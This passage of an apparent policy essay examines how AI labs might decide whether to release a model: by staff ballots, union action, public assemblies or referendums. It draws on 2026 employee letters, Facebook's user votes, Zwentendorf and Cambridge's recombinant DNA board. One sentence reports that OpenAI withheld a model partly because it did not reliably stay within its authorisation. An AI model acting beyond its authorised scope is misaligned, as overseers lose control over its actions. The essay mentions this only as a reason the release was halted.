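The dispute was over who should lead OpenAI, but it also matters for releases, because a board that wants to stop a release needs the company to keep functioning afterwards. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust replaced directors to block a launch, it would also risk leaving the company unable to function.

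### The letters of 2026

In 2023 the staff used their power to restore a chief executive, but much of their organising in 2026 favoured caution. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace that research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

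The number of signers soon reached 1,224, according to a count by AI researcher Andrew Trask from the evening of 28 July, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because some people are slow to update LinkedIn when they change jobs. The Google figure is the least reliable, because the signers included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, and 10,219 is a small fraction of Google's whole workforce.

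The meaning of signing also depended on where the signer worked. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. Even so, many signers withheld their names. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

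The organisers got so many signatures partly by asking for little. thezvi praised the wording for going about as far as it could without losing signers, and acknowledged that it was deliberately ambiguous. The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies were in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The two might well vote differently on whether to pause training tomorrow.

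Pressure for a pause became more open in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, six of the dozen AI company employees interviewed said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

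According to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of those developers might not agree. The employees may therefore have been asking for something one company was unwilling to do alone. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause among themselves. A vote at one developer would not remove either obstacle, although a clear result might make it harder for executives to claim that their staff would never accept a delay.

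### Why signatures are not a poll

None of this shows what most employees want. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who had not signed the July letter may have disagreed with it, been busy, or not wanted their names on a public list. The dozen people in the New York Times report and the two dozen in Mills' were willing to talk to a journalist, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues. Members of private group chats can also be misled, because someone who reads fifty alarmed messages a day may forget that most of the company isn't in the chat.

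A representative survey would be much more informative, and it need not be large. If 400 of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees were chosen at random and all answered, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure. Getting them all to answer would be difficult. Suppose only 200 do, and 120 of those favour a pause. The reported figure is 60%, but support in the whole sample could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on what the other 200 think. If those who didn't answer are mostly afraid of being identified, a survey by the company's own personnel department would be the wrong way to reach them.

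The survey should also ask about specific choices. People who want to stop training and people who only want a better filter would both answer yes to "Are you worried about AI safety?" More useful questions would be whether the company should delay a particular model by a month, and what evidence would change the respondent's mind.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff may soon hold a vote with legal effect, though it will not be about safety testing. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the company backed a bid for union recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of the members who voted were in favour. Google said there had been no vote to unionise, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Both statements are accurate, because the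 vote was held only among union members, who are the employees most likely to want a union.

The campaign is mainly about military customers. Staff want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore a pledge, which it dropped in February 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

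On 20 May, Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had offered talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the staff, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said that it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that it would cover 1,200 staff. Her article is sympathetic to the union and relies largely on its supporters.

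Even a large majority might not give staff a say over contracts. Steinhorn reported that management argues the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. UK law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. The union could therefore win the ballot and still have to persuade Google to discuss contracts, the subject that led people to join.

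The right to refuse work is the demand closest to a safety power, but it is weaker than a stop right. An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for a military customer stops only her own part, and the company can give the job to someone else, whereas a sailor who suspends flying on an aircraft carrier stops it for everyone. If eight of the ten people who understand the system refuse, though, the project may stop anyway. The company would also learn something it could not learn from a petition, because each of the eight would have given up work they were presumably good at.

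### What staff can enforce

Petitions by Google's employees have had mixed results. In 2018 the company gave up a US Department of Defense contract after thousands of employees protested. In 2026 it signed a deal that let the department use its AI for classified work, although more than 600 employees opposed it. A DeepMind employee said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each. The employee also said that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop working on improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model.

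Such a strike could be effective because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. The Brookings essay, apparently written in early 2025, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people had known how to build a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. But this scarcity also gives employees very unequal power. Forty people who run the training system could halt work in a way that four hundred salespeople could not. A strike by those forty would show how badly the company needs them, but it would be weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

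Employees also have more leverage for some demands than for others. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft would let them continue the same work, perhaps for similar pay. Employees who want their company to stop a project have no such offer, because competitors hire people to build models. If they resign one at a time, the company replaces them and the project continues. Staff who want more caution may therefore do better to stay and refuse particular tasks, as Mishkin's advice implied.

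The threat of a strike may not stay effective. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. A formal vote would stay effective for longer if the company committed itself to it while it still needed its staff.

Another limit is that UK law protects strikers only if their dispute with the employer is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike purely over who may buy a model could fall outside that protection, so a union would probably have to frame the dispute around what its members must do at work.

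### Designing a staff ballot

A company that wanted to hold a staff vote would first have to decide who counts as staff. The July letter's signers included a consultant at Anthropic as well as recruiters and account executives. Contractors may have spent months testing a model that a new employee has never used. The company should fix the list of voters before anyone announces the question, just as Arbitrum records token holdings before a vote opens. Otherwise managers could add a department they expect to agree with them.

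Giving every employee an equal vote can hide what the specialists think. Suppose the 200 safety researchers who tested a model and 1,800 other employees vote on its release, and 80% of the researchers and 40% of the others oppose it. The release passes by 56% to 44%. The company could publish each group's result as well as the total. It should combine any group of fewer than about 20 people with another, so that nobody can work out how an individual voted.

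The vote should be secret, and someone outside the company should run it. British law already requires an independent person to conduct a union recognition ballot. Employees who vote through the company's own login system have to trust that nobody will look at how they voted, which is hard when they know how much the company records.

A secret ballot protects voters but not people who campaign. Before a vote, somebody has to argue openly that the model isn't ready, and their manager will know who they are. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 for taking part in protests against an Israeli government contract, according to The National. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers would make some people nervous, whatever the true reason for it. The company could reduce the risk by including a statement from each side in the ballot papers and letting a group sign each one, or by letting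 an outside evaluator present the opponents' case.

Employment contracts can also silence people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reported that some DeepMind researchers in Britain found a clause in their contracts that barred them from criticising Google for life. Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, and it dropped the lifetime part for new hires. Steinhorn reported that by December Google was also considering amending existing contracts. British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from disclosing, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. But an employee who thinks the company has merely accepted too much risk may be unsure whether the law covers her. In a June 2024 open letter quoted by VentureBeat, employees of several AI companies similarly pointed out that ordinary whistleblower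 protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The rules for a ballot should therefore state that employees may tell any other voter what they think of the release.

Employees also need enough evidence to form a view, which for a vote of all staff means an independently checked summary. The question should be exact, unlike the vague July letter. For example, everyone who votes yes to "Should we release this model before the filter blocks 99% of known attacks?" is voting for the same thing.

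Low turnout need not invalidate a staff vote. A rule that disregards any vote in which fewer than half the staff take part rewards opponents of a proposal for staying away. Suppose that out of 2,000 employees, 900 want to delay a release and 300 don't. If all 1,200 vote, turnout is 60% and the delay wins. If the 300 abstain, turnout falls to 45% and the result doesn't count. The company can publish the turnout when a vote is advisory. If the vote is binding, it could require a minimum number of votes in favour, which opponents can't affect by abstaining.

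### Shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its employees' financial interest easier to see, because they can now look up each day what their shares are worth and can guess how delaying a model would affect that value. On 24 November, the day Mills' report appeared, the shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall.

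Suppose an employee holds $2 million of shares and expects a delay to cut the share price by 5%, which would cost her $100,000. In a ballot of 2,000 people, her vote would decide the result less than 2% of the time even if opinion were evenly split, so voting for the delay costs her less than $2,000 on average. She therefore has little financial reason to vote against her conscience. A director with the same holding on a board of seven is far more likely to cast the deciding vote, and so has more reason to think about the money. Critics of large ballots tend to overlook this argument for them. But people with shares in a company may sincerely come to believe that its products are safe, and that bias affects their votes however unlikely those votes are to decide the result.

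Shares also give employees some reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower the share price. But employees can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to other people has no such limit.

A stock market listing can also weaken employees' conflict of interest. Before a listing, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI was doing in November 2023, so a single decision can put years of savings at risk. After a listing, and usually after some months in which insiders may not sell, they can sell gradually and invest elsewhere. The company could ask voters to mark on the ballot roughly how much stock they hold, and publish the results for each band. If support for a release rose steeply with the size of voters' holdings, readers would have reason to discount it, though not entirely, because the largest holders are often the longest-serving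 employees, who may also know the most.

### Who joins and who leaves

The electorate changes as people join and resign. Coxon signed the July letter and left Anthropic in September. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who both signed it while at Google, had left by late October, mainly over the company's military work. Each resignation drew public attention to the dispute and removed a critical voter from the company.

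Suppose 55% of a company's staff favour delaying risky models. Each year 20% of these supporters leave, compared with 10% of other staff, and the company fills the vacancies with people who are evenly split on the question. After two years, supporters of delay lose their majority, falling to 49% of staff, although nobody has changed their mind. If this pattern continues, their share eventually falls to a third.

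Selection could also work the other way. People worried about AI may choose a developer with a reputation for safety, which could partly explain why a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed the letter. But such people may also trust the company's leaders more than they should. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were "Dario-pilled", meaning they followed their chief executive too readily. An employee of a rival is not a neutral source, but the risk exists at any company that hires people for their belief in its mission. If a chief executive announces his view before such a vote, the result may mostly reflect how much the staff trust him.

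A company could recover some of the missing opinions by asking people who left in the past year the same question and reporting their answers separately. Some will be bitter, and others will work for a competitor. Former employees also won't have seen the latest tests, so they shouldn't have a binding vote. But if 45% of current staff and 85% of recent leavers thought the company was taking too much risk, the board would have good reason to ask why the two groups differed so much.

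## The public as voters

Most of the people a release could harm don't work for the developer, and many don't use its products. Suppose a doctor uses the developer's email assistant, and it forwards a patient's letter to a stranger. The patient never agreed to the company's terms, gains little from the time the assistant saves the doctor, and would have no say in a staff vote.

### A say for those who bear the risk

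The usual argument for including the public is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes it as a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. Having a say lets people join with others to reduce risks they would otherwise probably have little control over.

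A customer who dislikes an AI assistant can cancel their subscription, but a patient affected by someone else's use of the assistant has no subscription to cancel. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger if the decision affects third parties, for better or worse, if those people can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify involving them. One of the paper's examples is the choice of safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release.

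In *The Right to AI* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and colleagues want the public to help set the goals of AI systems and the risks those systems may impose, not just have a right to complain afterwards. People would take part through local AI councils and public audits, much as residents might help plan a city. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that after a certain stage of development, a private company would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that most people would share in the benefits.

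Affected people might improve a decision, for example by pointing out harms that the test team overlooked. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that they should have a say even if the outcome stays the same, because a developer that listens to them treats them as equals. They cite research showing that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavourable one, if they think the process was fair. In one experiment, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

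Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division. Either way, the experiment gives a developer some reason to doubt that publishing its safety framework will be enough to win people's trust, although the stakes were far lower than in a release.

### Who counts as the public

Someone still has to decide who is affected, a question political theorists call the boundary problem. The email assistant might expose the emails of a few thousand people, whereas a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could endanger anyone on Earth, as well as people not yet born.

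Being affected by a decision can't be enough to earn a vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a person choosing whom to marry may deeply affect the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to vote on her choice. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, adds that candidates for a university job do not sit on the hiring committee. She separates the question of who should decide from that of how they should decide, and thinks the all-affected principle is more useful for the second. On this view, a developer must consider the patient's interests but need not give him a vote.

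Defenders of the principle can narrow it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Someone killed by a biological weapon can no longer do either, unlike a rejected suitor. This version would support giving the public a say in the most dangerous releases, but perhaps not in the release of the email assistant.

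The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone who must obey a decision should have a say in it. An AI developer gives orders to its employees but not to the patient, so this principle supports a staff vote more than a public one. The principle therefore excludes many of the people who bear the risk.

A vote can't settle who should get to vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Frederick Whelan, a political theorist quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, made this objection. Who votes can easily change the result. Suppose 55% of the 300 million people in a developer's home country would accept a release, but only 30% of the 700 million people elsewhere would. The release would pass in a home-country vote, even though only 37.5% of the two populations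 combined would accept it.

Valentini concludes that no general principle can settle who should vote in every case, and that the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is practical. This seems right, but it gives whoever defines the voting population a good deal of power over the result. A developer should not have that power, since it could choose the population most likely to approve. A parliament or an independent body could define the population before anyone knows which model the vote will concern.

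### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. The first of his five objections is that nothing about AI calls for democratic legitimacy. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain, he thinks AI has pervasive effects only as part of an institution that already has power. If a welfare office uses software to check claims, for example, citizens can hold the office to account through the government they elect.

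Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not have their current influence without their algorithms. Their reply seems even stronger for an AI model that can break into computer systems, because the model creates a danger that the company would not otherwise pose.

Himmelreich also considers public participation redundant because it overlaps with existing forms of government. But laws leave many choices open. Wielinga and Buijsman give the example that if a law required AI-generated text to carry a watermark, this would not mean voters had agreed to let companies replace translators. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act leaves the decision to release a model with the company.

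His objection about resources is harder to answer. Participation takes time and money, and the people with the least of both are often the ones a bad decision would harm most. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them about the rules for AI rather than its design, because design questions take more work. Even so, an assembly of 100 people that meets for ten days takes 1,000 person-days. A large developer could do this for a rule that will last two years, but would struggle to repeat it for every release.

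Himmelreich also argues that broad participation creates moral oversights of its own, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. If hiring software discriminates against a minority, a majority vote may leave it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process that effectively represents the minority would probably help. But they accept that majority voting is unlikely to be enough and that there may be better ways to prevent such injustices.

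In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, though they accept that democratizing it may have drawbacks. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of asking more people to take part directly.

An agency that answers to an elected government could decide whether to release a model. Its staff could read the secret evidence and reach a decision within days, which few public votes could do. The agency would still need to know how much risk people would accept, but it could ask the public about that without asking them to decide on each model.

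### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels of public participation, partly inspired by the levels used to describe self-driving cars. At each higher level, an organisation gives up more of its power to a democratic process. The examples below apply the levels to a rule on whether the email assistant may send replies without the customer's approval.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company can still do | Example |
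|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Make the whole decision | Managers write the rule |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Choose the question, interpret the answer or ignore it | An assembly says customers should "stay in control", and managers decide what that means |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it under a process or criteria set in advance | The assembly writes the rule, and the company may veto it only if tests show it would cause more leaks |
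| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Refuse only what is infeasible or outside the agreed question | The company must apply the assembly's rule |
| L4 | Makes a binding decision whenever a set condition is met | No longer choose whether to ask | A new assembly meets before each major version of the assistant |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such decisions happen | No longer control this area of decision-making | A system of public bodies decides when to review the rule and who takes part |

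An ordinary advisory vote belongs at L1 and a binding vote at L3. At L1, the public's advice has no effect if the company does nothing. L2 differs in that the company must then carry out the public's decision.

A higher level is not always better. If the participants are poorly informed, moving from L1 to L3 may simply bind the company to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the participants represent the public, understand the issue and can resist manipulation, whether the company can carry out their decision, and whether outsiders trust the process.

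One organisation can also work at several levels. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on the company's social networks. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, and Ovadya and colleagues place them at L4. Its broader policy advice is not binding and belongs at L1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level alone does not make a body very democratic.

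Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an AI company might put decisions about releasing a new model at L2 and decisions about its model rules at L4. They do not explain this example in detail, but the difference makes sense. The company can publish its rules and revise them later, but it may have to keep some evidence about a release secret, and it might find a new danger after the public approves the release.

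The company could also limit its veto over releases, so that it could block a model the public had approved but could not release one the public had rejected. It could then still act on a late warning, but could not overrule the public where it has the strongest financial reason to make the wrong decision.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook, now part of Meta, tried public votes long before it released an AI model. After users protested against a change to its terms of service in February 2009, the company withdrew the change and promised to let users vote on future rules. It later agreed to hold a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on a proposal. The result would be binding only if at least 30% of active users took part.

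| Vote | Facebook's proposal | Votes cast | In favour | Turnout | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms and principles | About 666,000 | 74% | 0.3% | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Changes to its terms and data policy | About 343,000 | 13% | 0.04% | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | An end to these votes, and more data-sharing with companies it owned | About 669,000 | 12% | 0.07% | Adopted both changes |

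By December 2012 the site had about a billion users, so a binding result would have needed about 300 million votes. That was more than twice the number of people who had voted in the US presidential election a month earlier. The 30% rule therefore gave users almost no power, and the company could treat the fact that more than 999 million people had not voted as permission to proceed.

Like the staff letters of 2026, the votes against Facebook were weak evidence of what most people wanted. The company could have learned more from a random sample of 1,000 users. It could also have given the sample a summary of the arguments and a few hours to discuss them, which it could hardly do for a billion users.

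### Asking smaller groups about AI

AI companies have mostly chosen smaller groups. The figures for the first three projects in the table come mainly from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026). Landemore advised OpenAI on its grants and has also defended workplace democracy.

| Project | Participants | Question | Binding? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | How could a company gather public views on AI's behaviour? | No | Each team received $100,000 to build and test a method |
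| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | No | Anthropic trained a research model on the result and used one principle in a public model |
| Meta, Community Forums, 2022 to 2024 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries for the first forum, and more than 1,000 for each of two later ones | How should Meta handle bullying in virtual reality, and how should chatbots behave? | No | The answers informed policies and products |
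| OpenAI, public input on its Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Which answers should a chatbot give to difficult requests? | No | OpenAI changed some of its rules |

In Anthropic's project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and reworded the results for use in training. Landemore reports that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, about people with disabilities, in a public model.

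Some of the other contributions were too vague to guide a model. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own method of public deliberation, cites "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits" as examples. It blames the organisers for not explaining the task and the limits of the technology, which seems fair. The same people might have given much better answers after a day with experts.

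Ovadya and colleagues rate the project at L1, because Anthropic decided how to interpret the results. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had agreed in advance how it would merge, change or reject the principles, or L3 if it had promised to adopt them. Meta's AI forums were also at L1.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 project, participants compared possible answers to difficult requests, and OpenAI checked their preferences against the document. The preferences mostly matched it. Where they differed, OpenAI accepted some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected a few.

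None of these projects let the public decide whether to release a model or how much risk a release could impose. A rule set by the public might still affect a release indirectly. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation. If the public had already set a rule for exactly when a model must ask permission, testers could have measured the model against it. But OpenAI would still have decided whether failing the test was serious enough to stop the launch.

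### Were the companies glad to give these questions away?

Critics suspect that the companies chose questions they did not want to answer themselves. *There's a model for democratizing AI*, an essay on OpenAI's grants, quotes examples from the call for proposals, such as when AI should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. OpenAI had good reason to let someone else answer these questions, since any answer would annoy some customers, but it did not ask how to divide its profits.

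The essay offers the 2023 strike by American screen actors as a better model. Film studios wanted broad rights to use AI copies of actors, and the union's members stopped work until they got better terms. They had enough power to refuse the studios' demands, so they didn't need to reach a friendly consensus. The public has no union that can strike against an AI developer, though a government can create a similar power by law.

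Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite interviews in which people who work on AI described public involvement as brief and limited to narrow questions. Companies seldom let outsiders help choose which problem to address. Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge a company's decisions as well as take part in its consultations. To do this, people need ways to organise, independent information and a separation of powers. For instance, a consumer group that wanted to challenge the email assistant's release would need test results from someone other than the company and a separate body that could act on its complaint.

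Ovadya and colleagues defend the early projects as practice. Companies must learn how to choose participants, explain the issues and use the results, and taking on too much at once can backfire. Harmless questions are also a sensible way to test a new method. A company that began with a binding vote on its most dangerous model might make a serious mistake and discredit public votes.

That was a good defence in 2023, but it has become weaker because the companies have yet to give the public the larger role that the earlier projects may have been practice for. Landemore wrote that OpenAI's grants never led to anything close to what a company with its reach could do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its models. A small internal team had written it with input from the models and a few outside experts.

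### Austria's finished nuclear plant

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start a nuclear power plant that their country had already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. Parliament had passed a law allowing the plant to operate, and the referendum was on whether that law should take effect.

About 64% of the electorate voted. The law lost by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the plant never started.

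Voters had heard experts argue for and against nuclear power in public debates that the government organised from 1976. The government had found no permanent place for the radioactive waste. Voters also had far more technical information than they could get about an unreleased AI model, because the developer would have to keep some of the model's weaknesses secret.

The vote was also about the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who strongly supported the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who favoured nuclear power apparently voted no in the hope of removing him. The result was so close that their votes may have decided the plant's future. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election with a larger majority. A referendum on an AI model could go wrong in the same way if people used it to punish the company's chief executive.

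The decision lasted anyway. In December 1978, parliament banned nuclear power. Supporters of the plant tried for years to reverse the decision, and the owners kept it ready to start until 1985. The 1986 Chernobyl accident ended any serious chance of reversal, and in 1999 Austria put the ban in its constitution.

It is harder to say whether the voters were right. German reactors of a similar type ran for decades without a major release of radiation, and Austria built a coal plant nearby, which had its own drawbacks. But Austrians also had to decide how much risk of a rare disaster they would accept, and later safety records cannot answer that question. The vote shows that a public decision can stop an expensive project at the last moment and remain in force. However, the companies and the state had already spent the money, and would have lost much less if the vote had come before construction.

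### A lay board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a smaller group much more time. The microbiologists who had paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974 resumed it two years later under national safety guidelines. This research combines genetic material from different organisms, and some scientists feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July 1976, the city council asked researchers to postpone those experiments for three months and later extended the pause.

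The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the eight worked on recombinant DNA. They usually met twice a week and spent more than 100 hours on the subject, including a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required. The laboratories would have to train their staff, check the bacteria for antibiotic resistance and monitor whether any had escaped. A city committee would oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law in February, about seven months after the pause began.

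The decision turned out well. The feared epidemics did not occur, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The rules may have helped companies there by making clear what the city would allow. But the experiments may never have been very dangerous, in which case a careless board would have had just as good a record.

The board could ask for extra safeguards until its members were satisfied, whereas the Austrian voters could only accept or reject a finished plant. The board's unanimous report suggests that people without specialist training can agree on a technical risk if they have enough time and can question experts who disagree.

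Cambridge is only one case, and the comparison with AI is limited. The city manager chose the board's members, so they were not a random sample of residents. The board dealt with a few laboratories that inspectors could visit, and whose scientists published most of what they knew. It did not have to judge a new model every few months. A board like this would be better suited to setting conditions for a type of release than to approving each release.

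### What people want, and the Statement on Superintelligence

Surveys suggest that many people would welcome slower AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

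Opinion looks more divided when people describe their feelings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a survey on generative AI in which 31% of respondents were worried and 17% pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Someone can be excited about AI and still want safety rules, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But neither shows how people would vote on a particular model. A person who prefers safety to speed might still vote to release the email assistant next month if a delay meant another year of answering messages by hand.

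In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

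The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that developers should never create superhuman AI, or should wait until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute has a clear interest in the result, but Gallup's figures show a similar pattern.

Under the statement, superintelligence would stay banned until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it, so neither group could lift the ban alone. If the public said nothing, the ban would remain. Under Facebook's turnout rule, by contrast, low turnout left the company free to do as it liked.

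The statement is short and does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 60% in a survey, a two-thirds majority in a referendum, or agreement in every large country. The boundary problem is hardest here because superintelligence could affect everyone. If 70% of people in one country supported superintelligence and 70% in another did not, both sides could claim that the public agreed with them.

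### Landemore's three-tier plan

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a way to ask the whole world what it wants from AI. She had earlier called for a global citizens' assembly, but she now fears there may not be time to organise one before AI companies make irreversible decisions. Her plan therefore starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones if time allows.

The first tier would be a consultation through AI models. OpenAI said in June that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each month, and Google and Meta reported similar numbers for their assistants. The companies could ask these users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months, with separate results for regions that disagreed.

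In 2025 Anthropic tried something similar on a smaller scale, using an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. This shows that a company can collect answers quickly, but not that it can summarise them fairly or that its users represent everyone else.

In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI models moderating. Participants could replace the draft's recommendations and correct the reasons the models had given for them. The third tier would consist of citizens' assemblies in every country and region, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. Landemore would like the United Nations to organise the global assembly so that the companies would not own the result.

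She acknowledges serious problems with the first tier. It would give no say to people who don't use AI, some of whom may be the most worried about it. The models also lean toward certain values. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that their apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of the countries surveyed.

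Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft so that their disagreements are recorded. This would help less if the models shared a bias. The companies could instead give the anonymised answers to independent researchers, who could check the draft against a random sample of them. That would take weeks rather than years and would not require trusting the models.

The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although many governments violate it. She thinks countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on AI chips. This would only work if the countries that control the chips accepted the constitution.

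It would also be of little use in judging any particular release unless someone turned its principles into tests. A developer could not work out from "AI should respect people's privacy" whether one misdirected message in two million is acceptable. The second-tier groups could discuss that figure, with an explanation of how a leak would affect the patient and what the assistant would save the doctor. A regulator or outside evaluator could then check whether the model met the limit they chose.

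## Voting on rules, on decision-makers and on their conduct

If a group of citizens decided how many messages the email assistant may misdirect, they would influence every later release without voting on any of them. After a leak, they could meet again and judge whether the company had kept to the limit. People who vote before or after a safety decision have weeks to think, and they need less confidential information than people who vote on the decision itself. But rules can be vague, and a judgement may come after the harm is done.

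### Four jobs for a citizens' assembly

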